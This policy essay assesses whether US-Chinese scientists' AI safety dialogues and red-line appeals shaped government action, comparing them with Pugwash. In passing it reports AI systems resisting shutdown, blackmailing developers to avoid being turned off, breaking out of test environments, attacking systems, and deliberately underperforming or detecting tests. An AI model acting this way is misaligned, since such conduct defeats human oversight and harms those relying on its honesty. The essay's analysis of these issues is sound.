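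At a conference of the Beijing Academy of AI in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. The next month, the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks they meant. For the rest of the year, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become the official institute. The government appears to have avoided choosing between them by letting them form a network.

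The governments' actions match the scientists' statements only in part. France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025, and neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA is concerned with catastrophic risks, as one would expect from its founders. But the Venice signatories wanted national authorities that could demand a safety case, and CnAISDA has no power to demand anything. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself, although several of its members do.

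China would probably have wanted a body like CnAISDA even if the dialogues had never taken place. Singer and colleagues trace the idea to the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and the British and American institutes announced there, with the Oxford statement as one of several earlier steps. They also think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. Ten jurisdictions already had institutes by the time it launched. Without Yao, Xue and their colleagues, though, CnAISDA might well have looked more like the French and Indian institutes. They deserve more credit than any joint statement. The dialogues probably helped them by making them better known abroad, which is useful for an organisation whose job is to meet people from other countries.

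In July 2025 an official of China's main planning agency confirmed that the founders had acted "with the support of the government". That week, CnAISDA ran the first main session on safety at the World AI Conference, China's largest AI event. It also released an updated set of voluntary company commitments. Five more firms had joined the original 17, and signatories now promise to prevent unspecified risks "in frontier fields". Concordia AI found the companies' accounts of how they keep their promises rather generic.

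### Two texts from Shanghai

The 2025 conference also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. Several resemble the Venice statement, including those on emergency response, sharing information about threats, and mutual recognition of safety tests. The Shanghai dialogue cannot have produced them, because it ended the day before the plan was issued. They could have come from the Venice statement, issued ten months earlier, but British and American officials had been promoting shared testing since 2023, and none of the safety provisions that Concordia AI lists prohibits an AI system from doing anything. The plan also names no agency to carry it out.

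A year later Xi opened the conference himself. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) has 15 points, most of them about economic development and fairness to poorer countries. Two resemble the London declaration of that spring. In one, the statement warns that new models threaten electricity, finance and other critical infrastructure, and asks leading AI companies to develop "with prudence" and install guardrails. In the other, it calls for joint action against terrorists and criminal groups who misuse AI. Another point proposes "behavioral boundaries" for AI agents, similar to the red lines of the 2025 dialogue.

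This is a better match than human control, because the London signatories had chosen the same unusual combination of subjects three months earlier. However, both groups were writing soon after Anthropic had restricted a model that could find unknown flaws in software, and it is more likely that both were responding to that than that one copied the other. The conference's statement also omits registration, independent approval and verification, the parts a government would be least likely to think of without the scientists.

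In September 2026 TC260, the body that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, went further than the politicians. Its new safety framework warns of "recursive self-improvement" and lists deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models, as the Beijing and Shanghai signatories had done. It also covers AI companies' reports of models that resisted shutdown or deliberately did badly in tests, which suggests that the framework drew more directly on the companies' findings than on the scientists' statements.

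### Bletchley came too soon

The Oxford statement appeared on 31 October 2023, and the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park the next day. China, the United States and more than two dozen other signatories declared there that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Oxford statement probably came too late to shape this declaration, because the British had already decided to concentrate on the most advanced systems and to invite China, and diplomats need more than a day to draft such a text.

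The British and American governments also announced their AI safety institutes at the summit, so the Oxford signatories cannot have inspired those either. At most, four scientists based in China made the invitation to Beijing look more reasonable by signing with Western colleagues. This was useful because the invitation was controversial in Britain.

Some of the same people did have influence as individuals. Bengio, Hinton and others had publicly warned of the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, early enough to affect the summit's choice of subject. After the summit, the British government asked Bengio to lead its international scientific report, with advice from Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The summit therefore led to more scientific contact between the two sides, and this effect was larger than any the Oxford meeting could have had on the summit.

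### Nuclear weapons belong to another dialogue

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This is the clearest limit on AI that the leaders of both countries have accepted, and people often cite it as evidence that red lines are possible. But the agreement is poor evidence that IDAIS had any influence, because neither the Oxford nor the Beijing statement proposed a nuclear red line.

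If unofficial experts helped at all, they more likely did so through the long-running talks on AI and national security between Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua and American think tanks. Fu also signed three IDAIS statements, but the nuclear question fitted more naturally into the security talks. In any case, the two governments had begun to discuss AI officially by then. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, their first meeting concentrated on military uses.

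### The official US-China dialogue

That first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to it the previous November. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists American officials from three departments and agencies and Chinese officials from six, including the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The website China-US Focus (2024) reported that the two sides made no decisions and issued no joint statement.

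One reason is that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls a "mismatch". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. IDAIS had shown its list of red lines to Chinese officials only two months before, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that either delegation raised it.

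The talks then stopped. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in September 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue. President Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing that May to start again, as Xinhua confirmed in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The London scientists had finished drafting a few weeks earlier, so someone could have passed their text to officials in time, but there is no evidence that anyone did. *Ahead of Beijing*, by Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, describes separate work towards a common position on loss of control. Kelly had served on the White House's national security staff, and Beall had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon centre. Given those careers, Kelly and Beall are at least as likely to reach American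 officials as a professor in Montreal is.

Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported a different explanation from Chinese commentators. They thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference on 17 July. The partnerships cannot explain the leaders' original decision, which came two months earlier, but they may help explain why the Americans followed up on it.

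The first exchanges took place in September, during trade negotiations, and the Chinese side called them candid and constructive (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

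Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest account of its agenda on 10 November. According to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Nine days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, and the results are hard to pin down because the two governments described them differently:

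- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI must not be autonomous in "major military actions", in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
- Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but he gave no details of what they would be or when they would apply.
- The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), has Xi asking both sides to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It mentions neither guardrails nor military operations.

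If Bessent is right, the military agreement is broader than the 2024 nuclear agreement because it covers any major operation. But the evidence for this is one American official's description in a television interview, and "major" is as open to dispute as "unduly" in the Beijing statement.

There seems to have been no separate November session of the dialogue. It has so far produced one round of talks alongside trade negotiations, an agreement to set up an alert channel, and a promise of guardrails. That is more than Geneva achieved, but very little. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, and Beijing objected. The Straits Times expects the leaders to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen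 even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The alert channel comes closest to what the scientists wanted. In Venice they asked states to detect AI incidents and prepare for emergencies together. In July 2025 Concordia AI, two Tsinghua institutes, the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (which later co-hosted the London dialogue) held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination. So experts from both countries had worked on the idea 14 months before the leaders adopted it. But Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and any official who read about OpenAI's agents attacking another company in July 2026 could have thought of one for AI. The experts may have made the channel easier to design, but officials probably did not need them to suggest it.

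### From Geneva to the Security Council

The UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Both came out of a report by an advisory body to the secretary-general, António Guterres. One IDAIS signatory, Zeng Yi, was a member of that body. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, say that their organisation had proposed such a panel and that its contribution informed the report. The idea was popular, so several groups can make similar claims, and all of them are probably partly right.

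The organisers of the Global Call hoped the Geneva meeting would produce a clearer set of red lines. Instead, Guterres announced a pledge on children's safety, a fund, a network for training and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. Hickok and colleagues support red lines and would presumably have mentioned any that governments adopted there, but they mention none.

On 7 September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on the countries that host AI development or supply its parts to agree on international red lines, as the appeal had demanded. He gave two examples of AI that is "too powerful": systems that escape their testing environment, and systems that blackmail developers to avoid being turned off (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Türk could have known about the appeal, which was launched at the UN a year earlier, and his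 wording matches it. But his office had already recommended a ban on AI that could not comply with human rights law in 2021, and his examples came from the laboratories. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment in July, and several companies had published tests in which models resorted to blackmail. Türk may have taken the phrase "red lines" from the appeal, but these incidents gave him the reason to use it that month.

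Two weeks later, 128 of 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier (NYU Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the dangers of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

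Zeng had given the Council a similar warning in July 2023, when he said that AI might one day cause human extinction, but little followed. By 2026 many more scientists had signed statements, but real AI agents had also carried out break-ins, and the heads of the companies responsible were asking for rules. The break-ins and the companies' requests probably made more difference than the signatures.

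Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the Council. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Amodei wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. All of this would fit in an IDAIS statement, and one of his employees had signed two of them. But Anthropic has its own researchers working on these questions, so the resemblance doesn't show where he got the ideas. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation and emergency response. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that international talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

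Trump had been blunter the day before, telling the General Assembly that his country wanted no part of any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). In effect, he was rejecting both the Global Call and the international body in the Venice statement. He still made a deal with Xi that week. The American government seems willing to discuss AI risks with its main rival, as long as no international organisation gets any authority over American companies.

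### Autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed limiting weapons that select human targets on their own for more than a decade, so their talks are a useful example of how red lines fare in negotiations. Guterres had asked states to start negotiating an agreement by 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed doing so at a weeklong conference in Geneva in November.

The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Activists blamed Russia above all, and also the United States, for the failure. The talks take place under a weapons convention with 128 parties that decides by consensus, so one government can block what most others want. Tegmark complained that states had decided "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

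The scientists in the dialogues never proposed such a red line, so they are not responsible for this. But it weakens the claim that red lines are the easiest thing for rival powers to agree on. The danger was familiar, a majority of states supported a treaty, and the secretary-general had set a deadline, but no treaty followed because powerful armies want the weapons.

### Accidents, executives and rivals

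Of the competing explanations, laboratory incidents best account for the timing of events in 2026. Türk took his examples from them, and the UN's scientific panel described the Hugging Face attack in detail just as the General Assembly opened. They may also explain why Trump, who said in September that he would encourage AI, "not rein it in", promised guardrails with Xi in November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that, between those two statements, technology outages in the United States became enough of a political problem that he replaced the White House's cyber director. No IDAIS statement appeared between September and November.

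Incidents don't explain everything governments did. Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May, before the July attack, and China had founded its safety association more than a year earlier.

Company heads had more public access to political leaders than any scientist. Altman spoke to the Security Council and then dined at the White House with Trump and Xi. But this access did not get them what they wanted either. Altman and Amodei asked for international standards, and at the same meeting Kratsios opposed a global regulator. Rivalry between the two countries best explains what their governments refused. American officials want to keep their lead, China wants to catch up, and neither would welcome inspectors. Bessent defended the military agreement with China and in the same interview called America's technological lead the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models.

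The scientists seem most likely to have influenced the choice of people and institutions in China. For the decisions of 2026, they can reasonably claim at most that they had already worked out some proposals that officials could use when they suddenly wanted to act. Apart from Zhang's remark in Venice about unnamed policies, no government has said that it used an IDAIS text, so even this claim is unproven.

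### The end-2026 deadline

The Global Call demanded that governments reach an agreement by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, they have not done so. The table compares each of the organisers' ten candidate red lines with the closest action governments have taken.

| Candidate line | Nearest step by governments | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Biden-Xi understanding of 2024 | Accepted in principle by two states |
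| Autonomous weapons | Talks extended to 2028 | No negotiations on a treaty |
| Mass surveillance | UNESCO recommendation of 2021 | Not binding, and widely ignored |
| Impersonation | None known between states | No agreement |
| Children's safety | Pledge announced by Guterres in July 2026 | No treaty |
| Mass persuasion | None known between states | No agreement |
| Cyberattacks | US-China alert channel | Provides for warnings but forbids nothing |
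| Weapons of mass destruction | Older conventions on biological and chemical weapons | No new rule for AI |
| Self-replication | Warning about self-improvement in a Chinese standards framework | No limit |
| Termination | General statements about human control | No duty to keep systems easy to shut down |

Governments have made the most progress on the red line on nuclear command, but the two leaders accepted it ten months before the appeal. Russia might also join them. Trump, Xi and President Putin held their first three-way meeting in November and agreed to keep discussing nuclear risks, although reports of the meeting do not mention AI. On self-replication and termination, the lines that matter most to people who fear losing control of AI, governments have only described the danger or stated a principle.

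A fairer standard might be the organisers' own, more modest plan, which required only a General Assembly resolution or an announcement of treaty talks by December. Brazil and its partners tried something like this for autonomous weapons and were blocked. No group has publicly offered to do the same for the other red lines.

Guterres has in effect moved the deadline. On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN held with Barbados in Bridgetown, he asked for an international framework to manage AI risks, with independent oversight, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) adds that he wants countries to develop it within a year, so by late 2027. He also asked for less than the Global Call did. He spoke of comparable assessments, common terminology and lessons from serious incidents,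 and did not want to assume that one approach suits every country, whereas a red line would need to be the same everywhere. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to hold governments to the new date.

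## Whether the AI dialogues play the same part

Near the start of their IDAIS statement, the scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 wrote that scientists and governments had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" by working together across borders when the Cold War was at its worst, and that humanity now had to coordinate again. They did not name Pugwash, and because they credited scientists and governments together, they did not have to say how much each had contributed. The evidence supports the more modest claim that scientists' meetings changed a few important minds and probably contributed to the ABM Treaty. Nobody knows whether there would have been a nuclear war without the treaty.

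Gardels's essay on the Venice meeting called IDAIS a similarly urgent exchange to Pugwash, which it credited with influencing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the test ban, the ABM Treaty, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The comparison holds IDAIS to a standard of influence that Pugwash itself may not have met.

Calls for an "AI Pugwash" are older than IDAIS. In July 2023 Slaughter and Chehadé, in *AI's Pugwash Moment*, proposed a new Pugwash movement of scientists, philosophers and humanitarians from every continent. Slaughter once headed policy planning at the US State Department, and Chehadé ran the body that coordinates internet addresses. They conceded that AI promised as much good as harm and that its destructive power was still mostly theoretical. They thought there were already plenty of proposals, so the movement's job would be to connect people and get those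 proposals adopted. Their plan is closer to the Global Call than to a closed meeting of two rival groups. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cited Pugwash as an example of what scientists can do, and advised AI researchers to learn how arms control experts think about verification and deterrence.

Other writers reject the nuclear analogy. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that it distorts the debate about regulation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that the analogy makes people expect too much control over the spread of models. Both objections are reasonable, but they concern whether governments can control AI models as they control uranium. They are compatible with meetings between scientists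 from rival countries, since the case for meeting rests on a shared danger and poor official contact. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), from a Finnish foreign policy institute, offers a similarly limited defence, drawing lessons from arms control about racing, taboos and communities of experts without claiming that the technologies are alike.

### Four functions, two efforts

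| Function | IDAIS | Global Call |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel | Fails so far, because only one end reaches a government | Fails, and the organisers never intended one |
| Joint technical work | Fails so far, because the scientists have signed policies but designed nothing | Fails |
| Spread of ideas | Cannot yet be judged | Cannot yet be judged |
| Lasting trust | Holds among a small core | Fails, because signatories need never meet |

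A private channel needs participants on both sides whom officials will listen to. The organisers' accounts of IDAIS describe briefings for Chinese officials but none for American ones. Soviet scientists at Pugwash could talk to Jerome Wiesner, who later advised President Kennedy. Yoshua Bengio, whom Chinese scientists can talk to at IDAIS, would still have to find someone in Washington to pass their views to. A government may have used the dialogues to pass a message, as Kissinger used his Pugwash contacts in 1967, without anyone involved disclosing it. If the participants' memoirs later reveal this, the assessment will need revising.

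To support joint technical work, the Beijing signatories asked for a stronger network of researchers, visiting positions and in-depth workshops. But the dialogues have produced recommendations to governments and developers, and nothing like the sealed seismic stations of 1962, a design that addressed a specific problem that had blocked a negotiation. The Global Call's organisers have held workshops to refine their candidate red lines, which is useful consultation but not technical work by rival powers.

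It is too early to judge whether the dialogues' ideas will spread to governments. The argument against missile defence took eight years to get from a Pugwash paper to a treaty, and after three years it still looked like a failure. The Beijing red lines are less than three years old, and the Global Call is newer. But a wait of eight years is harder to justify for AI than it was for missile defence, because it would be too long if the London signatories are right that small groups will have some state-level cyberattack capabilities by the spring of 2027.

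The four founders signed together in Oxford in 2023 and again in London in 2026, despite a change of American president and repeated disputes over chips. This shows continuity, but on a very small scale compared with Pugwash. According to *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations*, Pugwash had held more than 275 meetings by late 2002, about six a year, and more than 3,500 people had attended at least one. No crisis comparable to the Cuban missile crisis has tested the AI scientists' relationships.

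Contact between the two sides is also much more common than it was between the Cold War superpowers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. IDAIS can add conversations about limits on AI, which co-authors of a technical paper have no particular reason to hold. Unlike Pugwash, it cannot claim that the two sides would hardly know each other without it.

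### Who has to agree

Governments owned all the missiles in the 1960s, so anyone who wanted fewer of them had to persuade governments. In his conversation with Brookings, Edelman points out that the private sector invented AI, with a lot of help from universities, and that no state has a monopoly on it. Even if IDAIS convinced the American and Chinese presidents, they would still have to make their countries' companies comply.

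Governments can control what private companies do when they want to. The US government decides which chips American firms may sell to China, and the Chinese government decides which chatbots may serve the Chinese public. Private ownership makes an agreement harder to enforce because there are more parties to watch. But it also gives scientists a second audience, the companies themselves, which can change how they test their models within a month, without waiting for a treaty.

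Part of that audience seems receptive. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that on 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they might be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to control its pace. IDAIS is badly placed to draw on such people, because its four full lists of signatories include only one employee of a leading Western developer.

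Bringing in more of them would raise a different objection, that AI scientists often work for or founded the companies they want to regulate. The physicists at Pugwash had no such financial stake in the hydrogen bomb. The founder of an AI company gains if the rules burden his competitors more than himself, and he may not notice that this has affected his judgement.

But many Pugwash delegates were useful largely because of their ties to their governments. Company scientists could be useful for the same reason. They know what the newest systems can do and can take a proposal to the people who decide.

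Secrecy may cause more trouble than bias. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that rivals can often share research on managing risks, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". But much of what outsiders most need to know about an unreleased model falls inside those areas. Weapons scientists faced similar restrictions in the Cold War, but they could still discuss missile defence because the argument did not depend on secret designs.

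### No seismograph for AI

Physicists in Moscow and Washington can study the same seismic recording, but nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring the danger from an AI system. Tests measure particular skills, and a model may not show those skills if it detects that it is being tested. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds that other countries can fairly easily notice reactors or centrifuges crossing a border, but nobody can do much to stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. American and Chinese experts were still clarifying even what they meant by "loss of control" when they met in Munich in February 2026, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (CISS, 2026).

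This objection would be very strong if Pugwash's reputation depended only on the test ban. But the best evidence of its influence concerns missile defence, where the scientists' case rested on incentives rather than measurement. Even on the test ban, seismic data didn't prevent the official experts from quarrelling in 1959.

Experts from both countries have already discussed the same kind of argument about AI. Chris Meserole, who helped start a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, explained it in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Suppose each army can either test a new AI weapon for a year or deploy it at once. If American generals believe the Chinese don't understand how AI can fail, they will expect China to deploy at once and will be tempted to skip their own tests to avoid falling behind. Chinese generals who believe the same about Americans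 will be tempted too. Both armies then end up with unreliable weapons that neither wanted.

In the early rounds of the dialogue, each team wrote memos explaining how it understood AI failures. Each could then see that the other understood the problem, which removed one excuse for cutting corners. Meserole thinks these memos were among the most effective things the dialogue did. A rival who understands a risk may still decide to take it, so the memos have limits. But the exchange was very close to what happened with missile defence in 1964, and it didn't require an AI equivalent of the seismograph. The lack of such a measure is a much bigger problem for inspectors, who have to decide whether a particular system breaks a rule.

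### Statements and private talk

IDAIS has published a statement after every meeting. The first Pugwash conference also published one, but the best-documented changes of mind came from smaller, private meetings. When a group has to sign a text on the last day, its members spend much of their time on wording, and none of them can accept a sentence that would be hard to defend at home. The organisers of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks published nothing for the first few years, and Meserole believes this helped build trust.

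Unlike a private briefing, a published statement lets outsiders check what the scientists said, and it may reach engineers or smaller governments that nobody would have thought to invite. IDAIS also holds closed sessions with officials. If it holds meetings where scientists don't have to produce a text, it has not announced them. Those meetings would most resemble Pugwash at its best.

Access to officials is uneven too. IDAIS included briefings for Chinese officials, and a broader Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing in August 2026 covered both AI and trade. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists representatives of Chinese government agencies on one side and participants including the Asia Society, an American non-profit, on the other. A sceptic could worry that Americans at such meetings mainly learn what Beijing wants Washington to hear.

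Pugwash had a similar imbalance in favour of the Soviet side, and a few well-connected Americans were enough to make the contacts useful. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks have had such people, including Colin Kahl, who was leading the American team by 2025 and had been the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden. But American officials, unlike their Chinese counterparts, tend to lose influence when their party leaves office, and Kahl probably has much less under Trump.

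### Joint work in Singapore

Other groups do parts of Pugwash's job better than IDAIS. For joint technical work, the strongest candidate is the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities drawn from conferences that Singapore organised in April 2025 and May 2026. All four IDAIS founders are on its steering committee, but more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition in a personal capacity. They include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, companies with nobody on the four full IDAIS lists. Two researchers came from the institute under China's industry ministry, and others from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes. No listed contributor came from an American federal agency.

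The 2025 edition covered assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling them after release. In 2026 the contributors added a fourth area, helping society withstand failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also gave priority to tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and to ways of checking oversight that companies have handed to other AI systems. Contributors included Xudong Pan of Fudan University and Ben Weinstein-Raun of Palisade Research. Both organisations had tested whether AI can copy itself, so people in China and America who work on this red line were at least helping to write the same document.

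The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus on research, "not a policy document", and argues that agreeing on priorities requires each side to give up little. This explains why so many rivals could support it, and also why it falls short of the seismic stations, which would have required each government to accept foreign instruments on its soil. A closer equivalent would be American and Chinese engineers jointly designing a sealed computer on which one country could test the other's model. A list of unsolved problems is a sensible step towards that.

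Bengio's International AI Safety Report reviews existing research to give governments a common account of what scientists know. That could prevent quarrels like the one over seismic data in 1959. But the report is more like the UN climate panel's assessments than anything Pugwash produced, since its purpose is to summarise evidence, not to find a compromise between two governments.

### The quieter talks

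The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue comes closest to Pugwash as a private channel. It started in October 2019, four years before IDAIS. More than 40 members of the two teams attended its fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026. A foundation set up by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest has supported it. The participants have met in third countries, or online during the pandemic.

They have also found ways to discuss subjects that might otherwise have ended the conversation. In some war games, Americans and Chinese play on the same team. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of the scenarios so that even she could not tell which country was which. Each involved an accident neither side would want, such as an AI-enabled weapon firing by mistake, so the players had a reason to solve the problem together. The two teams also compiled a glossary of AI terms, which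 they published in August 2024. They modeled it on a glossary of nuclear terms that the five official nuclear powers had published in 2022 after ten years of discussion.

The organisers hint at a much larger success. Kahl noted that the participants had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that he was "proud to say" Biden and Xi had endorsed this in November 2024. He did not claim that the talks caused the endorsement. The United States had already adopted the principle as policy in 2022, so the experts cannot have given Biden the idea. They may have helped make it acceptable to the Chinese government, which is the kind of influence historians credit to Pugwash. In both cases, well-connected people discussed the ideas first, but there is no public record of what they told their leaders.

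In September 2026, two participants proposed narrower red lines in time for the next summit. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan would also forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons, and suggests a military hotline for AI incidents. Al-Sayed (2026) explains in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that a frequently cited model for such a hotline is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which grew out of a 1987 US-Soviet agreement. Neither government has endorsed the two experts' proposals.

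Ryan Hass of Brookings, who takes part in the dialogue, says he often hears officials and former officials doubt that such talks are useful. Edelman answers that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, and that they can deny any connection with an unofficial idea that turns out badly. He also says that the two governments talk out of mutual interest and do not trust each other. Xiao Qian thinks the dialogue has built trust, but she means trust among the experts, which is compatible with Edelman's view. Rani found much the same pattern at Pugwash.

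A second dialogue, mainly about the safety of military AI, brings in more countries. It is run by INHR, a non-profit with an office in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It includes retired generals and diplomats from 13 countries, among them Russia, which has no one on either of the Global Call's lists of people. INHR and CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* sets out 20 proposals from a working group on AI and biology, including screening DNA orders and naming an official contact point in each country. Fifteen organisations endorsed the proposals, including a biosafety centre at Tianjin University and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CNAS did not, because it never endorses proposals as an institution.

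Biology has also produced something close to an agreed red line. After unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly declared that nobody should ever create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. This red line has no qualifiers such as "unduly" or "substantially". It was probably easy to agree on because neither country has any use for such organisms, which is not true of hacking tools.

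Pugwash also left much of the work to smaller groups, so it would be unfair to expect IDAIS to do everything. But Pugwash could take some credit for those groups, because it had introduced many of their members to each other. IDAIS can't say the same of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, which began before it did. It has a better claim to credit for the work in Singapore, which its founders help to direct.

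### Rome and the return of the manifesto

Pugwash still exists and has turned its attention to AI. In July 2026 it helped organise a three-day assembly of Nobel laureates, held at the papal estate of Castel Gandolfo, on the danger of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Pugwash's secretary general, Karen Hallberg, describes the present in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) as another "historic crossroads", like the start of the nuclear age. Clarke counts more than 200 participants, including religious leaders, nuclear specialists and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

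The participants adopted the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Two of its demands resemble red lines. One is that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The other is that nobody should begin fully automated self-improvement of AI without the means to monitor and, if necessary, stop it. The participants also want a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems. "Reckless" has the same weakness as "unduly" in the Beijing statement, because every government will consider its own integration careful.

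The participants went well beyond AI by rejecting the idea that lasting security can rest on the threat of mutual destruction and calling for negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed time. Their position is much closer to the 1955 manifesto than to the Pugwash of the 1960s, which had largely accepted deterrence. It may be more admirable, but no nuclear-armed government accepts it, and officials who might have listened to a proposal about AI in command systems now have an easy reason to ignore the whole text.

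The Rome Declaration and the Global Call resemble that manifesto more than the conferences that followed it. In *AI for peace*, Diaz-Maurin (2026) presents the Rome text as an appeal to both world leaders and the public. Such appeals can make a problem harder to ignore, but they do not give rivals a forum where they might change their minds. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, quoted by Clarke, thinks the declaration's practical value will depend on whether governments turn its principles into rules.

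The published text lists no names, so readers cannot tell whether Chinese scientists supported it. Even if none did, a meeting could still follow, as one did after the 1955 manifesto, which had no Soviet signatories.
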